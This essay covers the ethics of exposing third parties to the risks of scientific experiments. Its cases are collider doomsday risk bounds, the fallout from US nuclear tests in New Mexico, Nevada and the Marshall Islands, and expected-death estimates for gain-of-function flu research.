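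Bethe wrote in reply to Dudley that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but he may have remembered more certainty than there was. In 1991 he called Teller's idea "absolute nonsense", but in March 1946, when the US Navy was planning to explode a bomb under water, he had written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that public concern about a chain reaction was "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946). *Time* reported that he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been.

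In Bethe's and Compton's accounts, everyone who assessed the danger before Trinity was a physicist working on the bomb. The project was secret, so nobody could have asked the public. In Germany, Hitler did hear of the danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

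### Strange matter at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared three kinds of disaster. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or they might make a strangelet. The third fear was that, if the vacuum is not in its lowest possible energy state, the collisions might create a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

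Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and a strangelet is a small clump of it. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might convert them into more strange matter until the planet was gone.

In a commentary quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson listed the unlikely things that would all have to be true for strangelets made at the RHIC collider to destroy the world. Strangelets would have to exist, form reasonably stable lumps and carry a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. RHIC would also have to be able to make them. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but Glashow and Wilson added that repeating the word "unlikely", however often, would not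 calm people's fears of so total a disaster.

Reviewers therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space and include some heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon and each other for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone by now and stars should be exploding more often than they do.

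The comparison is weak because a cosmic ray hits something standing still, so whatever it creates flies onward at great speed and might pass through the Moon without harm. A collider's beams meet head-on, and the debris can come almost to rest inside the Earth. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, addressed this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, magnetic fields would slow them, new stars would absorb them, and astronomers would see the stars explode.

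The CERN group used the observed rate of such explosions to calculate that RHIC had less than a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth quickly during its planned ten years. The limit for a slow destruction, lasting up to a billion years, was one in 500,000. Brookhaven's own panel of physicists based its limits on the survival of the Moon. Its first limits ranged from about one in 5 billion to one in 10,000, depending on the assumptions.

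Each of these figures is an upper bound. If the risk were greater, we would probably have noticed the effects in the sky, but the true risk could be anything below the bound, including zero. Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

### Kent's objection to the bounds

Both groups at first presented their bounds on the risk as reassuring in themselves. The Brookhaven panel wrote that even its weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", although the weakest allowed a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The CERN group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but its bound works out at a one in 500 million chance of destruction per year, which allows near-certain destruction over that period.

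Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. The CERN group's main bound allows up to 120. The Brookhaven panel later tightened its weakest bound to one in 100,000, which still allows 60,000. Kent thought it clear that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, say through a radiation leak. People usually consider a gamble on a huge loss at least as bad as the equivalent certain loss, so a risk as large as the bound should be no more acceptable.

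Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which require an operator to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million per year. The accidents those rules cover would typically kill fewer than ten people. An accident that killed everyone would kill about a billion times as many, so a consistent policy would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. If the lives of future generations count too, Kent's rough calculation lowers the limit to 10⁻²². Either limit could serve as the figure that the Zika panel did not give for its near-zero standard for third parties.

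Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. Kent also considers better replies. One is that he counts the possible harm from the experiment but not the value of the knowledge. He grants that this value could justify accepting some risk, but then physicists should have argued that RHIC was worth the risk instead of calling the risk negligible. Another is that nature already exposes everyone to a greater risk. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about one in 100 million per year, which is ten million times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, itself stricter than usual. But nobody chooses the asteroid risk, and people don't usually accept that others may add to a danger because it already exists in nature.

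Kent showed that the reassurance given to the public about RHIC was unsound. He did not try to show that the collider was dangerous, and he set aside the theoretical arguments, which the Brookhaven panel regarded as sufficient on their own. The panel withdrew the reassurance after he complained, but its revised paper did not say what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the uncorrected text.

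### Black holes at CERN

By 2008 CERN was ready to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful collider ever built, and public worry had shifted to black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make tiny ones. Physicists expected them to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. Some physicists had proposed using collider black holes to test for it.

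Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, wrote a three-part safety analysis. First, they argued that several different theories all imply that black holes made in a collider would evaporate rapidly. Second, if that was wrong, cosmic rays would also be making stable black holes, and any with an electric charge would get stuck in the Earth or the Sun. The survival of both is evidence that such black holes are harmless. This argument doesn't cover stable black holes that lose their charge, but known physics makes that combination implausible. Third, for that case, they calculated how fast a black hole would consume the Earth. In some scenarios it would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime. In the faster ones, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

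Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Someone with one ticket in each of five national lotteries would have a better chance than that of winning all five jackpots.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

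Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The figure in the report is P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Safety reports usually leave out the second half of the formula, which covers the cases in which the argument is flawed.

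Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first half of the formula is about one in a billion. The second half is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The first row of the table shows this example, and each of the other rows changes one number.

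| Chance in the report | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Lowering the reported chance of disaster from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ makes almost no difference, because both figures are far below the chance that the calculation is wrong.

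A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper faced the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but the CERN group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 made a serious error. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

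The safety case for RHIC also had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so people would find their planet intact even in a universe where planets often blew up. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

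The last row of the table shows where the formula is weakest. If a flawed argument leaves only a one in a million chance of disaster, the reported figure merely doubles. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. The 1946 report, for example, had the wrong fusion rate for nitrogen, but the error made ignition look easier than it was. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed. They calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability would have to be below 0.15 percent, which they thought overly bold to assume without an argument. Many physicists would think 0.15 percent absurdly high, and the formula can't settle that disagreement.

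Several independent arguments for safety are more reliable than one, because all of them would have to fail, and Ord and colleagues praise the LHC analysis for having several layers of argument. If each of three arguments independently had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But arguments by the same two authors, drawing on much of the same physics, aren't fully independent. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had suggested a different remedy, that one team should make the case for safety and another should try to refute it.

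### Who reviewed the colliders, and what the courts did

Physicists wrote all of these safety reviews, and many of them were employed or commissioned by the laboratories that wanted to run the machines. Kent complained that theoretical physicists and administrators set the criteria for RHIC without representatives of the public or professionals in risk management. He wanted society, including experts with no stake in the work, to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Ord and colleagues called for an interdisciplinary group to examine the LHC, because how many expected deaths are tolerable is not a physics question. They correctly predicted that the LHC would start without such an examination.

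Outsiders could still sue. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had failed to stop RHIC in court, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the LHC. They relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the collider, so its contribution was not a major federal action.

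Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against him on different grounds. To have standing to sue in an American court, a person must show a credible threat of injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges found Wagner's fear of the end of the world too speculative to count as an injury. They added that CERN ran the collider and the US government could not have stopped it. Neither court decided whether the safety argument was sound. By the time the Ninth Circuit ruled, the LHC had been colliding protons for nine months.

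## Fallout from nuclear tests in New Mexico, Nevada and the Marshall Islands

The Trinity test exposed people who lived downwind to radioactive fallout. A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with radioactive debris and falls back over the following hours and days. This fallout irradiates people from outside, and they also swallow it with milk, water and food. The United States didn't ask for the consent of the people exposed to fallout from the about one hundred bombs it exploded in the open air in New Mexico and Nevada between 1945 and 1962, or from its 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific.

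### Trinity

A month before the test, two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust could endanger towns downwind. The project's doctors responded by sending monitors out along the roads, and about 160 soldiers stood by with vehicles in case people had to leave. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, put secrecy first, so nobody told the ranchers and townspeople anything. Afterwards the Army announced that an ammunition store had blown up. This cover story would also have let officials blame any evacuation on gas shells.

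Within hours of the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, monitors measured about 20 roentgens (an old unit of radiation exposure) an hour in a canyon some 20 miles to the north-east. Nine years later, American staff at the Pacific tests had a limit of 3.9 roentgens for a whole series of explosions. At the canyon's measured rate, a person standing there would have passed that limit in twelve minutes. The Army evacuated no one. Louis Hempelmann, who directed the health group at Los Alamos, later said that some residents had probably received too much radiation but that neither they nor the project could prove it. "So we just assumed that we got away with it", he said, as quoted in *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government's False Narrative about Trinity Test*, an advocacy group's article.

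Secrecy explains why the government didn't warn New Mexicans before the test, but it is a poor excuse for the silence afterward. The bombing of Hiroshima made the bomb public three weeks later, and the government still didn't tell New Mexicans to be careful with their milk or rainwater. Scientists also paid the area little attention. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model*, a history of the test's effects on public health, describes a bibliography of 447 technical reports on fallout, only 17 of which mention New Mexico in the title or location.

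The National Cancer Institute, a US government research agency, did not estimate the harm from the Trinity test until 2020. *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the doses to five organs from 63 radioactive substances, by county, age and ethnic group. According to *Up to 1,000 'downwinders' likely got cancer from Trinity test, study says* (Wyland, 2020), the institute's researchers also interviewed 210 elderly people who had lived near the blast. A companion paper, *Projected Cancer Risks* (2020), applied the doses to the state's roughly 580,000 residents. Its likely ranges for 1945 to 2034 are 210 to 460 extra solid tumours and 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers, with at most about ten extra leukaemias. The total could therefore approach 1,000, or be much smaller.

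The article that quotes Hempelmann accuses the institute of continuing a false story that nobody was harmed, an accusation that is hard to reconcile with an estimate of several hundred cancers. But the researchers projected those cancers from doses and from data on other irradiated groups, because they couldn't count them. Hempelmann was right that nobody could prove anything, since the extra solid tumours make up between one in 800 and one in 400 of all solid tumours in the population, far below the 10 percent increase that Hansson thought population studies could reliably detect.

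### Assurances in Nevada

Five days after Trinity, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, advised Groves to hold any similar test at least 150 miles from where people lived. In 1950 the government chose a site in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, which covers 94 explosions in New Mexico and Nevada, shows radioactive material spreading across the entire contiguous United States within ten days.

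Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could carry out weapons experiments only with "the express consent and direction of the President", renewed at least once a year. The President approved each test series, but people living near the Nevada Test Site had no chance to refuse the risk. The AEC gave them pamphlets, including a 1955 booklet that called them "active participants" in the test programme and praised them for accepting the risk without fuss.

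In the spring of 1953, sheep died in large numbers near the Nevada test site. In January 1954, after an inquiry, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that "it is evident that radioactivity from atomic tests was not responsible". Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power and weapons, quotes this statement in *ContamiNATION* (2024) and says the government classified the evidence to the contrary. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that government officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that finding.

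### Why the government won *Allen v. United States*

People downwind sued in 1979 after learning that they had received excessive radiation (Monson 1985, *Allen v. United States*). Eventually, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs alleged some 500 deaths and injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as samples and in 1984 found the government liable in nine. He found that the AEC had monitored people at random, given radiation badges to only a few residents and decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

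The government appealed and won in 1987. The appeals court explained its reasoning in *Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987). Normally nobody can sue the US government without its permission. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that permission for negligence, except for claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that calls for a judgment about policy. The exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion.

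Jenkins had treated high-level decisions, such as whether to test, as discretionary, and the work of carrying them out as ordinary activity that could be negligent. Shortly after he ruled, the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about aircraft inspections, holding that the nature of a decision mattered, not who made it. Congress had told the AEC to protect health but had not said how, so the AEC's safety and information plans were policy choices. The plaintiffs could not identify any occasion when staff had disobeyed a plan. Logan thought they were probably right that the government could have made better plans, but this was not enough to make it liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal.

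The ruling created a strange incentive not to order safety tests. The victims couldn't sue over the AEC's decision not to test milk, but they might have been able to if it had ordered tests and its staff had forgotten to do them. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result reluctantly, complaining that the rule "the king can do no wrong" had survived the American Revolution. He thought it unfair that cancer victims bore the burden of a programme that benefited everyone, but said that only Congress could change this.

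### The lithium mistake and the fallout mistake

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected five or six megatons, but the bomb yielded 15.

The bomb's fusion fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was the more common lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen than deuterium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, which releases a great deal of energy and a fast neutron. The designers expected the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, producing helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium added fuel, and the extra neutrons drove further reactions. The same mistake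 led Castle Romeo, the next test, to release 11 megatons, triple its predicted yield, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

The lithium error probably didn't decide whether fallout reached the inhabited islands. *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Department (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), reports that the designers had calculated 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning. It also argues that the expected yield would have contaminated Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 125 miles away. The history is defensive in places, but its measurements support this argument. Koon, a later shot in the same series, yielded only 0.11 megatons, less than 1 percent of Bravo's yield, but would still have given anyone living on Rongelap about 6 roentgens, well above the staff limit.

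The planners' more serious mistake was to believe that most of the debris would rise into the stratosphere and stay there. Ivy Mike, a 10-megaton test in 1952, seemed to support this, because nobody had found heavy fallout afterward. Scientists at a meeting on fallout concluded in December 1953 that no instrument had been in a position to detect Mike's debris if it had come down, but the task force still exploded Bravo three months later.

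The task force also set off the Bravo bomb on a reef, where the explosion scooped up coral and dropped it nearby. It knew that firing from a barge in the lagoon would produce less local fallout, and it used barges for four of the six shots. But Bravo was the most heavily instrumented test of the series, and the instruments needed solid ground, so the experimenters accepted more contamination to learn more.

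### Two days on Rongelap

The authorities moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll before the Mike test. Before the Bravo test, the task force thought an advance evacuation unnecessary, and the Navy's Pacific command thought it politically undesirable. The command also declined to keep ships ready for an evacuation, although the task force had warned it of a "remote possibility" that fallout would reach inhabited atolls. The head of the health division at Los Alamos had written in 1953 that there could "never be any positive assurance" that fallout would miss those atolls.

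The bomb exploded at 6.45 in the morning. At about ten, white powder began to fall on Rongelap and stick to people's hair and skin. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

That afternoon, a radiation recorder at an American weather station on Rongerik, the next atoll, went off the scale. The message reached the command ship at about four o'clock, but an aircraft that was supposed to be near Rongerik had flown a different route and reported clean air. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by nine that evening commanders knew enough to see that Rongerik and Rongelap would need evacuating. They ordered survey flights instead, and the orders stayed in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. The 28 servicemen on Rongerik left on 2 March. A destroyer began evacuating Rongelap at sunrise on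 the 3rd, and the last of its people were aboard by 11.30, more than two days after the explosion. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, later told the secretary of state that the evacuation had been immediate.

Kunkle and Ristvet give these estimates of exposure from outside the body, which leave out whatever people swallowed or inhaled.

| Place | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Evacuation |
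|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae (a fishing party from Rongelap) | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongerik (US servicemen) | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | 401 | 13 | None |

Many of the people from Rongelap felt sick, and over the next weeks they developed skin burns, lost hair and had low blood counts. Ailuk had the largest population and was never evacuated. Commanders expected a lifetime dose there of just under 20 roentgens and compared it with the limit for aircrews who flew through the mushroom cloud, even though those men were trained volunteers. Two available ships could have carried everyone on Ailuk, but the landing on Utirik had shown that taking people off through the surf was dangerous.

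The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for up to 1.6 percent of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the share at 55 percent among the 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports 30 thyroid cancers diagnosed in a screening of 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo.

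### The Japanese fishing crew

The *Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon*, was fishing for tuna about 85 miles east of the Castle Bravo explosion, with 23 men aboard. It was outside the official Danger Area, but the Navy had drawn that area to keep spies away, not to mark where fallout might land. Radar searches did not detect the boat. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

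The boat reached port on 14 March, and the Japanese press reported the story two days later. Strauss suggested privately that the boat was a "Red spy ship". The Americans offered medical help but would not tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, because that information could reveal how the bomb worked. The patients were wary of American doctors because they feared becoming "experimental material".

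Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died that September. American doctors blamed his treatment, which had included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. They may have been right about the immediate cause, but he would not have been in hospital without the test. Under SACHRP's test of causal proximity, a reviewer could decide not to count a death like his. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and paid Japan $2 million in 1955.

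### Project 4.1

On 8 March, five days after the evacuation of Rongelap, the task force set up Project 4.1, a study of "human beings exposed to significant beta and gamma radiation" from fallout. Eugene Cronkite, a Navy doctor, led it. His team examined the evacuees at a naval base and recruited unexposed Marshallese and Americans for comparison. The head of the Los Alamos health division wrote that "purely by luck, good or bad" they had obtained some unusually good results on humans.

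Many Marshallese believe that the United States exposed them on purpose. The main documentary evidence is an outline of experiments dated November 1953 that lists Project 4.1, a human study. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that clerks added the entry after the test by attaching slips of paper to the older document, and that earlier versions contain no human study. The same number had previously been assigned to a planned experiment on mice. An independent committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate radiation experiments also concluded in 1995 that the exposure was not a deliberate experiment. The evidence for an accident seems strong to outsiders, but people on Rongelap understandably don't trust it.

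The study was deliberate, however. The military, the weapons laboratories and the AEC all had a say in it, but nobody appears to have asked the islanders for informed consent, seven years after the Nuremberg judges had called consent essential. The islanders needed medical care, and the people studying them provided it. Walen argues that research uses its subjects but only endangers bystanders. By that distinction, the Rongelap people were bystanders on 1 March but had become subjects by 8 March, because researchers needed data from their bodies.

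Project doctors recommended that the Rongelap people receive no more radiation for at least 12 years. The authorities took them home after three years, in 1957, when radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal level. Brookhaven National Laboratory took over the medical follow-up. One official statement from these years described the return as an opportunity for "a most valuable ecological radiation study on human beings". The community left again in 1985.

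### A trustee with a conflict of interest

The United States governed the Marshall Islands as part of a trust territory under an agreement with the United Nations. The agreement required the United States to protect the inhabitants' health and land but also let it use the islands for military purposes. This was the only trust territory the UN classed as "strategic", which put it under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

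In February 1946 the American military governor asked the people of Bikini to leave their atoll for the good of mankind, and their leader, Juda, agreed. But the Navy had already picked Bikini, and it is unclear what would have happened if he had refused. Nobody sought even this limited consent from the people of Rongelap before the Bravo test in March 1954. Their leaders heard in February only that there would be tests on the neighbouring atoll.

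On 20 April 1954, Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. If that was impossible, they asked for all possible precautions, safety instruction and compensation. They explained that land was the basis of their people's life. In the American reply, the AEC and the State Department called the requests "eminently reasonable" and said that the tests served peace and security and that the islanders had no medical reason to expect lasting effects. In July the UN's Trusteeship Council asked the United States to take better precautions if it thought further tests necessary. The tests continued until 1958.

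The petition had some effect through diplomacy. India's delegate questioned whether a trustee could legally test bombs in a trust territory, and an American diplomat warned that close allies might not support Washington after another accident like Bravo. But the islanders had no vote in American elections, and the United States, their official guardian, was running the experiment. Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the tests, objected when Washington planned to say nothing about the evacuation unless it had to. He said that the evacuees were "wards of the Government" and that he didn't want to seem furtive.

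Residents of Utah and Nevada were better represented than the Marshallese because they could vote, but they voted without the facts about fallout. New Mexicans also had elected representatives in 1945, but only a few leaders in Congress knew the bomb project existed.

### The case for testing

The government defended the tests mainly as necessary for national survival. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and American leaders thought that only a superior arsenal would deter an attack. After Bravo, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected his proposal in a secret memorandum of 30 April 1954, which the National Security Archive has published. They argued that the United States was ahead by an uncertain margin and that the Soviets could use a pause to catch up and then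 break the agreement. They expected the military damage from a halt to outlast any goodwill it might win.

If the tests lowered the chance of nuclear war, they protected far more people, including people in Utah, than the fallout harmed. The task force did cancel two shots in the 1954 series when it judged them no longer worth firing. But nobody could measure the benefit any better than the harm, and the people who made both estimates wanted to test.

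The argument from survival justifies, at most, what deterrence required. That may have included a large bomb test in 1954, but it didn't include leaving people on Rongelap during the test or milk in Utah unchecked. Warning the islanders would have told the Soviet Union very little, since the world already knew that the United States was testing in the Pacific that spring.

The argument also leaves open who should carry the risk. Willard Libby, a chemist who advised the AEC and later joined it, thought that it might be better to set off bombs on reefs than on barges, because heavy coral dust would bring the radioactivity down nearby before it could spread around the world. Colleagues doubted the science. If he was right, testing on reefs would have cut the danger to billions of people by concentrating it on a few islands. Under Hansson's rule, the islanders would have needed a fair share of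 the benefits in return, and the protection of American cities would be hard to count as one.

### The test ban and the compensation programmes

Bravo caused an international outcry that helped lead to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space. They went on testing underground, so the treaty protected third parties without ending weapons development. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Still, the treaty was the only remedy that prevented exposure, and people who were not American citizens did much to bring it about.

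In 1995, Clinton's committee recommended that an independent panel review any plan to secretly release dangerous substances into the environment. It also urged the government to consider extending medical care to Marshallese on more atolls, but it recommended payments only for a narrow class of experiments.

Exposed Marshallese received no compensation until the mid-1960s. In the 1980s the United States put $150 million into a fund under an agreement that settled all claims, past and future, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal began to hear cases. The tribunal awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for damaged land. The size of the fund was set before anyone assessed the damage, and the money ran out. When the tribunal closed in 2010, landowners had received less than 1 percent of what it awarded them. American courts refused to order payment of the rest.

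In 1990 Congress apologised to people downwind of the Nevada tests and, through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, offered $50,000 to each of those who developed certain cancers. Claimants had to show where they had lived, but they didn't have to prove that fallout had caused their disease, which few could have done. The act left out people downwind of the Trinity test in New Mexico. It lapsed in 2024, and in July 2025, 80 years after Trinity, Congress renewed it, included New Mexico and raised the payment to $100,000.

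By November 2026 the renewed programme had received over 67,000 claims, approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). Most of the other claims were still pending in October (WBAP, *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M*, 2026). The act covers tests within the United States, so the people of Rongelap cannot claim. A bill introduced in August 2026 would raise payments to $150,000 and add Guam, but it is not law (Obee, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*, 2026).

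### Whether compensation can stand in for consent

The Justice Department calls these payments "partial restitution" to people who faced a higher risk of disease for the sake of national security. An economist might go further and argue that a high enough payment leaves the victims no worse off, so it hardly matters that nobody asked for their consent. Governments do something similar when they take land for a road and pay the market price.

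Compensating people for fallout differs from paying a landowner for land taken to build a road. The landowner gets paid whether or not the road later causes an accident, while people downwind get paid only if they fall ill with a listed disease. The others get nothing for having lived with the danger and, in many cases, the fear. A risk of cancer also has no market price. Consent would have let people name their own price or refuse. Instead, the government that exposed them set the sum decades later, after many had died. Money could not easily replace an atoll that the Marshallese regarded as the basis of their life.

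No single resident could reasonably have held a veto over national defence, so some people would have faced fallout without agreeing to it even under a much better system. Compensating them still shifts the cost to those who benefited, as McKay argued. If the AEC had known in 1951 that it would have to pay for each illness, it would also have had a reason to plan more carefully. The compensation law passed in 1990 came too late to influence tests that ended in 1962.

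Promising compensation in advance would also require exposure records to show whom to pay. In December 1953 the task force offered to supply radiation badges to people in the northern Marshall Islands, to provide legally acceptable evidence of any exposure. The Navy rejected the offer as impractical because too many atolls were inhabited.

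## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Unlike fallout, which weakens as it spreads, a virus multiplies, so one laboratory worker who catches a new and contagious strain could in principle start a pandemic. Most research on dangerous microbes carries little risk of this kind, because the microbes already circulate or pass poorly between people. Gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties such as easier spread, is more controversial. Scientists usually do it to learn how a natural threat might develop.

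### The 2011 bird flu experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, used different methods to find out. Each produced a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that best stand in for people in flu research. The US government funded the work, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams hoped to find genetic warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses.

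Fouchier presented his results in Malta that September and called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, at first recommended that the teams publish their findings without the methods, because it feared someone would use them to make a weapon. It later approved revised versions, and journals published both papers in full in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar experiments from January 2012 to February 2013.

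The argument then moved from terrorism to accidents, and to who may accept, on everyone else's behalf, a small chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier had his institution's approval and American funding, but nobody involved represented the people who would catch the virus if it escaped. The microbiologist David Relman, whom Selgelid quotes in *Gain-of-Function Research*, thought it unethical to endanger so many people while consulting only scientists. As described earlier, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson wanted to extend the principles that protect research subjects to this kind of danger.

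### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Both sides had argued mostly without numbers until Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) offered a rough calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They began with the accident record of American laboratories that handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the tightest US regulation. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year, so the rate was about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.

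They next needed the chance that an infected worker would set off a pandemic. In one simulation it was 10 to 20 percent, and in simpler models it ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Past flu pandemics have infected between 24 and 38 percent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. For the death rate among those infected, they used 60 percent as the worst case, the rate among known H5N1 patients, and 1 percent for a greatly weakened strain.

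| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a staff infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

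The article as first printed estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. That range doesn't follow from the article's own inputs, and later writers have copied the mistake. The table shows the figures calculated from those inputs.

The high estimate is more than a thousand times the low one, mainly because nobody knows how deadly such a strain would be. But even the low estimate is far above 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought nobody would have accepted running the RHIC collider if it were certain to kill that many people.

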